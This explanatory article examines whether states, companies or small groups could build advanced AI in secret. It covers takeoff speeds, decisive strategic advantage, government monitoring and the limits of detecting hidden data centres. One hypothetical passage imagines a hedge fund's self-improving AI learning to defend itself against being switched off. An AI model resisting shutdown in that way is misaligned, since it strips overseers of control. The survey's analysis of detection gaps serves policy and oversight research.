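# Could advanced AI be developed in secret? Covert state programmes, basement projects and government monitoring of private laboratories

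## What might be hidden, from whom, and why the speed of progress matters

In secret development of advanced AI, a state, a company or a small group builds AI far more capable than people while outsiders do not know about the work or how far it has got. Much of the discussion goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether intelligence agencies would anticipate such a project and how they would respond. The answer affects whether governments could enforce limits on AI and whether anyone outside a leading project would have time to object to it. It depends heavily on how fast AI improves once it reaches human level.

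### Takeoff speeds

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far above it. In Bostrom's classification, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Some writers use a two-way split instead. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) describes a "hard" takeoff, swift and radical, and a "soft" one, which is slower and produces fairly stable machines that do not go through exponential cycles of self-improvement. His division has no separate category for a transition of, say, eighteen months, the case where secrecy matters most.

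In a fast takeoff, concealment adds little once the process starts, because a government that learned of the project on the first afternoon would be about as helpless as one that never did. In a slow takeoff, a secret would have to survive decades of staff turnover and independent rediscovery, and noticing a few months late would put outsiders at almost no disadvantage. A moderate takeoff is long enough for an intelligence service to notice, ministers to meet and rivals to change course, so the people running the project have someone to hide from. It is also short enough that a few months of concealment could cover a large share of the transition.

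Bostrom cared about timing because a lead might give a project what he calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) chapter guide for an online reading group, follows him in defining this as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination (page 78 of his book). In his historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next (page 79). A lead of that size is trivial in a slow takeoff, but in a moderate one the leader may finish before the follower has properly begun. Acceleration widens the gap, so a project that enters takeoff only slightly late can still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence (page 82).

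If a project improves its models at *k* times the ordinary pace, then *t* months out of sight are worth *k* × *t* months of ordinary progress. Three hidden months at the ordinary pace put outsiders three months behind. At double the pace they are worth six months, and at ten times the pace, thirty. The tenfold figure comes from GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), whose 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), the paper estimates that if nothing obstructed the process, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half, and a year's research would then take about five weeks. This calculation gives an upper bound on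 what concealment alone could gain, because it assumes that outsiders stay at the ordinary pace, while rivals with comparable AI would speed up too.

A separate dispute is whether any lead in AI would be decisive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in Grace's guide that new technologies normally spread before a small group can exploit them. The usual historical example, the United States with its monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1945, is also doubtful. When one reader in Grace's group proposed it, another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would hardly have collapsed over a few cities. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world that way, the small groups involved could hardly have done so themselves. Her guide also records Bostrom's distinction between the number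 of people who work on a project and the number who control it (pages 83–84); a few people might control a secret project that employs thousands.

A government could have motives other than world domination for developing advanced AI in secret. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider development paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage to use if a catastrophic failure of global coordination is imminent. The actor might centralise control of a dangerous technology, or run a monitoring regime that catches any attempt to use it for destruction. A government persuaded by that reasoning could see getting ahead secretly as a public service.

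### Audiences and secrets

Calling a project "secret" doesn't specify what its members are hiding or from whom. They may be hiding it from the public, rival companies, their own government or foreign states. They may want to conceal that the project exists, where it is, how capable its models are or how they work. They can hide some of these facts while disclosing others. For example, a defence ministry can announce an AI programme but classify its results, and a company can publish its models' test scores but guard its training methods. Neighbours can know where a data centre is without knowing what its operators train there.

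Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable models, is a well-documented case. The company is publicly known, and in November 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. From mid-August to late October of that year, it let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, study internal data and interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) publishes conclusions about the company's speed. However, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. The public also had no access to the models behind the speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October.

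So the public knew that the project existed and roughly how fast it was moving, while METR knew a good deal about what the unreleased models could do. The company wanted its rivals to learn nothing about the causes of the speed-up. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Commercial interest and safety are both reasons to withhold these details, so an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed to the decision. McCandlish also said that policymakers, among others, struggle to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most of the research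 happens inside the companies.

A smaller episode from the same summer shows how a company can discuss a subject openly and still leave the public with a different impression from an insider's. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic described the boost that AI gave to its research as significant but less than a doubling. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares that sentence with the private version of the report, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic's staff thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR derived 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic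 risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa is a commentator with a case to make, and the numerical gap is slight, but it concerns what a government worried about takeoff would most want to know.

The speed of a takeoff can therefore be one of the secrets. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observes that the acceleration appears only when one counts internal models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one step upward, the rate of progress had not changed. People who saw only the products on sale could mistake the first months of a takeoff for ordinary progress.

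### Three kinds of clandestine actor

A covert state programme is an AI project that a government runs or sponsors while hiding its existence or purpose, mainly from foreign states and usually from its own public as well. A government can pay for large facilities and punish people who talk, but it also has to hide a large project or pass it off as something harmless.

A company can hardly hide that it exists, because it has investors, customers and job advertisements. But it can hide what its best model does, and it can use that model for its own research before anyone outside has seen it, a practice known as internal deployment. A company that conceals results hides them first from rivals, then from the public, and sometimes from regulators.

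A basement project is a small private effort with no secrecy laws to protect it. It stays hidden because few people know of it and it needs few visible resources. Bostrom took the possibility seriously because, if researchers publish most of the necessary insights openly, a small team might be able to put them together and supply the last piece (page 83). Larks, a reader in Grace's group, also credits him with the point that open publication tends to help small teams more than large ones.

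These actors can overlap. A laboratory that accepts a classified contract can become part of a covert state programme while keeping the same staff and offices. Inside any large organisation, a few senior people can hide the real state of a project from their own board or staff.

### Bostrom's monitoring argument

Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* has a short passage on monitoring (pages 84–85 in Grace's guide) that later writers still respond to. The sociologist Mark Carrigan quotes most of it in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*.

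Bostrom observed that, at the time he was writing, intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. He attributed this to a widely shared belief that superintelligence was nowhere near. On his account, the agencies had no motive to look, though they may well have had the ability.

He says the major agencies would probably start to monitor the groups and individuals doing the relevant research if prestigious scientists came to believe there was a substantial chance that superintelligence was "just around the corner". Any project that showed enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized", and political leaders might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas if they took the danger seriously.

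How hard monitoring would be depends on its aim. A government that only wants to keep track of the leader can concentrate on the several best-resourced projects. Preventing all unauthorised work is far harder, because many small projects and individuals can make at least some progress. Larks, in Grace's group, noted that a state can outrun small teams with its own project more easily than it can stop them all, so the difficulty of surveillance gives governments a reason to race.

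Bostrom argues that projects are easier to monitor when they need a lot of physical capital. His example is whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software by scanning it in fine detail. AI research is harder to monitor because, he wrote, it "requires only a personal computer", and people could do some of the theory with pen and paper. But he thinks agencies could, without much difficulty, identify most of the capable people with a long-standing interest in the field.

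Two things make it less certain that the agencies would succeed. Small projects intended to be secret from the start would be hard to trace. Officials might also fail to understand what they found, for instance if firms and academics with something to lose resisted the idea that their research was dangerous.

Sebastian Hagen, also in Grace's group, credits Bostrom with the suggestion that the intelligence agencies' apparent indifference might be a pretence. An agency that was watching closely would have good reason to look idle, because its targets would otherwise take precautions. The agencies' silence is therefore weak evidence about what they know. It is not evidence of secret surveillance either, since an agency that was not watching would be equally silent.

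The argument supports the view that, once the experts are alarmed, governments will probably find the leading project and can probably take it over, but cannot be sure of finding every other project. Carrigan thinks even this is politically naive, because it treats technology firms as outsiders to the national security establishment that the state must discover and seize. If firms and agencies already work together, a government may learn of a breakthrough through informal conversation. It may also be reluctant to move against a partner it depends on, and the word "promptly" does not account for this reluctance.

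### What has changed since 2014

The premise about the personal computer is now the most outdated. It was reasonable when the field seemed to be missing an idea. The companies at the frontier now train their models on very large stocks of specialised chips, and according to Exame, the September 2026 paper lists shortages of computing power among the factors slowing progress and says training a large model takes three months or more. Frontier AI now belongs with brain emulation in Bostrom's comparison, among the projects that need a lot of capital and are easier to monitor. The premise still holds for theory and small-scale experiments. The whole case for the basement project depends on how much computing power a small group would need to do something dangerous, which is an open question.

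However, tracking computing power can miss rapid AI progress. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, describes how AI systems could become dramatically more capable through better software alone, on existing hardware. There would be no new factory or power line for outsiders to notice. If a takeoff happens this way, an observer might know of every large data centre in the world and still miss the change inside one of them.

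Bostrom predicted that governments would monitor AI research if prestigious scientists came to believe there was a substantial chance of imminent superintelligence. That condition has also been met, which gives governments a reason to look. The September 2026 paper carries the names of Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and of senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They write that AI could compress years of progress into months or less, and they ask for a more open form of the monitoring Bostrom predicted. GovAI's summary proposes auditors embedded in the companies and compulsory reporting of how much AI research the companies have automated, how fast capabilities are rising and how they spend their research money.

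Researchers still leave traces that could expose a secret project, such as attending conferences or complaining to journalists, but these traces may become fewer. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI today, few enough for an agency to keep a list. According to the same summary, automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers in the form of copied AI systems. A future project might therefore need far fewer knowledgeable humans, leaving fewer people who could reveal it. This is an inference from a forecast that may be wrong. Bostrom's small team depended on open publication, which has shrunk among leading developers, as Anthropic's redactions show.

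### Whether a takeoff has begun

The best outside evidence on the pace of progress is METR's assessment of November 2026. Most models' scores on Anthropic's own capability index since October 2025 fit a rate of improvement 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall judgement, with its caveats, that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that figure very uncertain. Staff described the models mainly as assistants. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement, and it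 covers only one company.

According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance somewhat under half. The group names METR's report as its biggest single source, so its forecast is hardly independent confirmation of that report. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also expects much faster gains within a year or two. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, however, argues that AI can generate its own training material where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding, but may run short of data elsewhere.

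The September paper held that an intelligence explosion had not started but that the newest systems were probably close to the turning point. METR's later findings fit that description, since they show AI speeding up research that people still direct. This is plausibly the lead-up to a takeoff, but nobody has yet shown that it is. If the forecasts for 2027 are even roughly right, a moderate takeoff could begin before governments have any settled way of finding out what is happening inside the companies.

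## Three views on whether a secret project could succeed

A government without inspectors in the laboratories might still learn of a dangerous project through spying, trade records or talk among engineers. Writers disagree about whether it would learn in time. Some expect states to notice any serious project and step in. Others think a project could hide the important facts until it was too late to respond. Paul Christiano doubts that a hidden lead would be worth much, because he expects the rest of the world to catch up.

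Much of the recent argument comes from a dispute about deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. This works only if states can see what their rivals are doing, so the plan's critics and defenders have argued about how visible an AI project is.

### States would notice and step in

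The case for detection runs as follows:

1. A project able to start a takeoff needs a great many advanced chips, the electricity to run them and a large skilled staff.
2. States can trace these things through sales records, visible buildings, power use and the movements of well-known researchers.
3. States have every motive to look, because a rival that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate them.
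4. A takeoff of months or years leaves time for an agency to notice and for a government to act.
5. A government that finds the project can seize it, ban it or disrupt it.

Conclusion: states will probably find a serious secret project and step in before its lead becomes decisive.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, give the physical side of this case in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They write that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground.

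Hendrycks and Khoja also make a stronger claim about motive than Bostrom, who expected intelligence agencies to wait until prestigious scientists became alarmed. They reply to sceptics that spying on a rival's technology is the agencies' job even when the stakes are low, so the agencies don't need to wait for scientists' warnings. A government may have little need to spy on its own country's technology firms if Carrigan is right that such firms are already part of the national security establishment.

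Oscar Delaney's review of the deterrence debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), discusses timing most fully. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China watches. He thinks a takeoff of months to years "likely gives China time to notice and respond". He estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. That estimate covers both whether China would see the progress and whether it would understand its significance.

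The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips if they cooperated, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The method relies partly on suppliers' customer records, and the wider agreement relies on auditors and inspectors. A state hunting for a rival's hidden project would have far less access. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess and reports "substantial uncertainty" and differing intuitions among its members. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally, which suggests that it does not consider their present methods good enough.

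Using its AI may also expose a secret project. One reader in Grace's group imagined a hedge fund that secretly develops a self-improving AI to trade, break codes and read business documents. In this scenario, other traders would notice the fund's unnatural success at once, and an insider-trading inquiry would follow long before the AI had learned to influence politicians or defend itself against being switched off. This applies to projects that need their AI to earn money, but a state programme with a secret budget could avoid using its AI commercially for years.

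The last premise is much more likely to hold for domestic projects than for foreign ones. A government can send officials into a company on its own soil. It can use diplomacy, sanctions or sabotage against a foreign state's project, but any of these may fail, and sabotage could start a war.

### A project could stay hidden for long enough

People who doubt detection don't have to claim that a project could stay invisible forever. Their argument can be put this way:

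1. A project has to hide only until its lead is too large for others to undo.
2. During a takeoff, AI may improve faster than agencies can gather evidence, agree on what it means and persuade ministers to act.
3. Outsiders can see buildings, chips and power use, but these do not reliably show what an AI model can do.
4. Officials who do receive a warning may dismiss it, because experts or the project's own leaders assure them that there is nothing to see.

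Conclusion: a project could keep the decisive facts hidden for long enough to succeed, even if outsiders knew that it existed.

No single writer defends the whole argument. Bostrom raised the worry about firms and academics playing down the danger. Delaney adds a version that doesn't depend on anyone lying. He observes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they stay sceptical and turn out to be wrong, Chinese officials could have good intelligence on an American project and still misjudge it. He points out that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than tracking its development by espionage.

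Hendrycks and Khoja disagree. They say that many analysts in the American national security establishment already understand the stakes, and that it would be prudent to assume Chinese analysts are just as alert. Their point about analysts is reasonable, but analysts who give a warning also have to convince the politicians above them, who will hear from other experts too.

Economic statistics might not reveal a secret project. Another of Grace's readers compared a superintelligence to a large island with a lot of internal trade. Statisticians count what separate parties buy and sell, so they would miss value that an AI creates and consumes inside its own project. A laboratory that used its best models only for its own research could be growing extremely fast while the economy around it looked normal.

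#### The observability argument

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the fullest account of why observers can see hardware but not capability. Arnold accepts that states should track compute, chips and data centres. But progress also depends on algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning more from the same data, so an observer who measured only hardware could rate two data centres the same even if their AI models differed greatly in ability.

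That observer can make two mistakes. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. They might then sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. Or they might miss a powerful new model architecture and do nothing while China reaches superintelligence.

Arnold's real example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model appeared in January 2025. The company had spent considerably less than American developers spent on frontier models, and its engineers partly credited better algorithms. Arnold cites a report that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The episode is good evidence that governments can misjudge a company by looking at its resources, but weaker evidence about secrecy, because DeepSeek announced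 its result.

Arnold raises other difficulties. A breakthrough may be over before an agency understands it clearly. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and an agency would have to monitor them all. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason to spread false information understating its progress. Rivals will also resist spying with strict secrecy and counterespionage, because the spying that reveals their capabilities can also be used to steal their methods.

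Other critics of deterrence share his doubt. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will see one another's progress clearly enough to recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* describes the proposed red lines for AI development as unclear and impossible to monitor.

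The main reply is that spies and insiders can report a project's capability, so states do not have to infer it from buildings. Someone inside a laboratory, or an intruder in its network, can learn how a model scores on internal tests and how much of the research the model now does by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, which leaves their information open to well-resourced states. Delaney agrees that the United States probably lacks the security to stop China from following technical developments inside American projects. Arnold also calls Western laboratories' security "shockingly lax", though he thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate.

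The reply refutes the claim that outsiders cannot learn what a hidden model can do. It is less convincing about a project designed to be secret, because the evidence of poor security comes from commercial laboratories that hire openly and compete on speed. Automation may also leave fewer human sources. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that an AI system has no disgruntled employees for rivals to bribe or recruit. A spy's report is also useful only if it reaches someone who believes it. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they regard this as a danger of any race to superintelligence, whatever states decide about deterrence.

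A foreign state would therefore probably learn of a large facility well before it learned how capable the models inside were. Whether that delay would be long enough for the project to succeed depends on how long the takeoff lasts.

### A worked example of staying hidden

A simple model shows how much the timing matters. Suppose that a project faces the same chance of discovery every year, and let T be the mean time to discovery. In a short interval of length *d*, its chance of escaping notice is about 1 − *d*/T. Multiplying these chances together over a period *t* gives:

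chance of staying hidden for time *t* = exp(−*t*/T)

The values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured T for a secret AI project.

| Mean time to discovery (T) | Still hidden after 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 1 year | 61% | 37% | 5% |

If detection takes five years on average, a project has a better than even chance of staying secret through a three-year takeoff. If it takes one year on average, the project would almost certainly be found during a three-year takeoff, but would have better than one chance in three of staying secret through a one-year takeoff. Optimists about detection can therefore be right that agencies eventually find most projects, but wrong that they would find one in time if takeoff is short.

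A government also needs time to act on what it finds. If it takes four months to interpret the evidence and intervene, a project in a one-year takeoff has to hide for only eight months. With T at one year, its chance of success rises from 37% to 51%. More watchers would lower that chance. If five agencies search independently and each would take five years on average to find the project, the average time until one of them finds it is one year. In practice they would look for the same signs and miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller. The first agency to find it might also keep quiet.

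The constant rate of detection is the least realistic part of the model. A large project is probably easiest to notice while its builders are buying chips and putting up buildings, and the risk of detection may then fall. It may rise again as people leave the project, or when its leaders start to use the AI on the outside world. Public alarm about AI would also make agencies search harder, perhaps just as the takeoff began.

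Projects also differ in how easy they are to find, so those that stay hidden tend to be the harder ones to find. Suppose an analyst initially thinks T is equally likely to be one year or five. If the project is still hidden after three years, the analyst should put the chance that T is five years at about 92%. Other things being equal, the longer a project has stayed secret, the less likely it is to be discovered in the following year.

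Discovery rarely happens all at once. An agency might find a data centre in a few months but need years to learn what the models there can do. Arnold in effect argues that the gap between these two times is large, while Hendrycks and Khoja think spies can make it small.

### Secrecy gives no lasting lead

Christiano set out his general view of decisive advantages in a short 2014 text for Grace's guide. His argument also applies to secret projects, because a hidden lead is of little use to a group that soon loses it.

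1. New technologies normally spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or coalition.
2. A small group with better technology will still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage outweighs its smaller size.
3. A technology is more useful the more widely people deploy it, so a small group will usually sell or lease what it has.
4. AI would be an exception if it brought an abrupt and enormous rise in productivity, which is conceivable but unlikely.

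Conclusion: large groups will overtake small ones, and a small group's technological lead will not become lasting control.

This argument is harder to apply in war, because a group that shares its technology may strengthen an enemy. Christiano thought that even then groups would form coalitions and share technology until only a handful of competing factions remained.

Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The team could then do the work of an organisation that spends $10 trillion a year, at a time when world output was close to $80 trillion (2014). In the discussion under the guide, he called this "a modest fraction of total output" and added that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

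The figure depends on the size of the team. A state programme spending $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion. Christiano's objection is therefore much stronger against a basement project than against a large covert programme.

One reader of the guide thought even the original figure was too demanding, arguing that a project might need to overpower only part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, and could steal resources instead of earning them. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war. He thought governments were significantly more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to plunder the world without serious consequences. He did take seriously the possibility that AI research could suddenly become far more valuable than everything else, in which case a company with 0.01%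 of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

#### The accelerating leader

Bostrom's point that acceleration widens a lead is also an answer to the scale objection. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's summary of the chapter, quotes him as saying that the leading project might gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast."

Suppose the leader's capability doubles after eight months, again after four more, then after two, then after one. A follower goes through the same steps three months later. At month eight the leader is 1.3 times as capable as the follower. By month fifteen the leader has doubled four times and the follower twice, so the leader is four times as capable. Half a month later, after another doubling, it is nearly seven times as capable, although the follower is still only three months behind. If capability had kept doubling every eight months, the ratio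 would have stayed at 1.3.

This shows how a modest lead could become decisive, but it assumes that the leader's speed comes from something the follower doesn't yet have. Grace pointed out that most of a project's progress comes from the rest of the world until its own AI does most of the work of improving it. This suggests that, until then, the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Her guide also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher and never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. If he is right, a hidden team is unlikely to leap ahead with a single insight.

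Followers might also copy the leader. Bostrom thought that a rival who monitored the leader closely could still need months to change its approach. Larks, in Grace's group, asked why a rival with the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another reader answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach would lose, and that the code might be suited to hardware different from its own. Stealing a finished model would be quicker still. Delaney notes that if the follower can steal models late into the takeoff, there may never be a large lead. He adds that China's smaller stock of chips could leave it uncompetitive even with the same models. A secret project has an advantage because rivals can't easily steal from a project they don't know about, while its staff can still read what the rest of the field publishes.

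Later work has not settled the question. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, yet still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage. He later added a note saying that the original argument "made a big mistake", so the 30% should carry little weight. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, and its author calls the work speculative. Everyone would notice a country growing that fast, so secrecy could protect only the beginning of the process.

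Christiano disagrees with Bostrom only in part. In the same discussion he agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, "especially if it came as a surprise to most of the world." Secrecy could create that surprise. By 2026 he also expected much faster progress than the world was used to, which makes his exception for abrupt change more relevant. But if many laboratories shared that fast progress, none of them would gain a decisive lead.

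### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Several of the disputed points are factual, including how much compute a project needs when AI does most of the research and whether a state could hide that much. If the requirement is very large, any secret project would probably be detected, except perhaps one run by a great power. If better software can replace hardware, small groups become more dangerous and satellites become less useful for detecting projects.

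Another question is how reliably people reveal secret projects. The main answer to the observability argument relies on spies and insiders, so it matters how often and how quickly they have exposed secret programmes of similar size. It matters just as much whether officials believed them, because an agency can learn the truth and still fail to persuade its government to act.

The value of a hidden lead depends on how sharply progress accelerates once AI does the research, and on how quickly methods and finished models reach rivals. If they spread within weeks, Christiano is probably right and a secret project gains little. But if they take a year to spread and most of the takeoff happens in that year, the project could win even if its rivals had known its location for months.

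## Could a state hide the computing power?

To train frontier AI in secret, a state would need a very large stock of advanced chips and somewhere to run them. It could try to hide the site, or build it openly as a commercial data centre and hide only the work inside. Satellite images and trade records can expose a hidden site, but they reveal much less about what a visible one is used for.

### What an outsider can see

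The most distinctive part of a large data centre is its cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and the machinery that removes it usually stands outdoors or on the roof. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures a site's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat but fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd.

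An observer can search satellite images for data centres without the state's permission. Aircraft and drones give a closer view, but the state can refuse them its airspace. Neither kind of image shows whether the computers inside a data centre are training a frontier model or serving customers.

Researchers outside government already find data centres this way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated the capacity of one Meta site from land-use maps, gas turbine permits and pictures of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Permits and land records help most in countries that publish them. Even there, researchers can learn more about the hardware than about its use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in its directory of sites, estimates the power supply, cost and chip types of a data centre in Nebraska,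 but labels the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

Electricity records can reveal a large load that stays flat day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. An observer needs the utility's cooperation, or a spy inside it, to see these records. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. A state could also generate its own power to keep the load off the public grid, although a big power station is hard to hide too.

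Chip purchases could give the earliest warning, because a project has to buy its chips before running them. The supply chain depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Their records show how many chips exist and who first bought them, but an outside government needs the companies' help, or legal power over them, to read those records. A large order would not prove that a secret project exists, because it could also come from an ordinary cloud business.

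The buyer may also be a front company. According to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of finished chips) from TSMC, in breach of US export controls. TSMC is the most concentrated point in the supply chain, yet it did not stop the purchases or even notice them promptly.

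Public tenders sometimes show what a military wants to buy. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analysed several hundred tenders from the Chinese army's procurement network, according to a Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025). Reuters found demand for Huawei chips among organisations linked to the army, but could not verify all the tenders. Civilian and military buyers also overlap. One entry in C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) concerns a university's work on the remote control of container terminals. The same university has also supplied a design institute belonging to a state-owned shipbuilder and defence manufacturer. A secret programme would presumably not advertise for chips.

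Other technical signals are weaker. The heavy traffic between chips during training stays on the site's internal network, so an outside eavesdropper would see only occasional transfers, or nothing if the operator cut the site off from the internet. Sensors can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, even underground, but someone has to place them near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a country.

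### How small a site can observers find?

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, set out to find where enforcement of an AI agreement would break down. They conclude that hidden chips are the weakest point. Inspectors can watch a known site of any size, but unknown sites are much harder to find the smaller they are.

| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power draw | Visible cooling | Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment |
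|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Hard to conceal, but a hidden site remains possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable unless the state actively conceals it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to detect |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | No distinctive external sign |

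The number of places to check also rises quickly as facilities get smaller. A 2023 estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, though it probably misses many in China. An intelligence agency could examine that many sites one at a time. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States alone use about 0.1 MW.

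The 10 MW threshold rests on one piece of open research, an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A real search would also have to deal with false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 industrial buildings, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to investigate.

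Their estimates for the smaller sites suggest that strict treaties would be hard to enforce. One draft agreement from 2025 would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites reliably find. Enforcing it would depend on chip records and human sources.

Deliberate concealment makes all these estimates less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", and list active concealment among the subjects they have not investigated enough. But they expect independent detection methods to complement one another. For example, a site that looks like an ordinary building from above may still use far more electricity than an ordinary building would.

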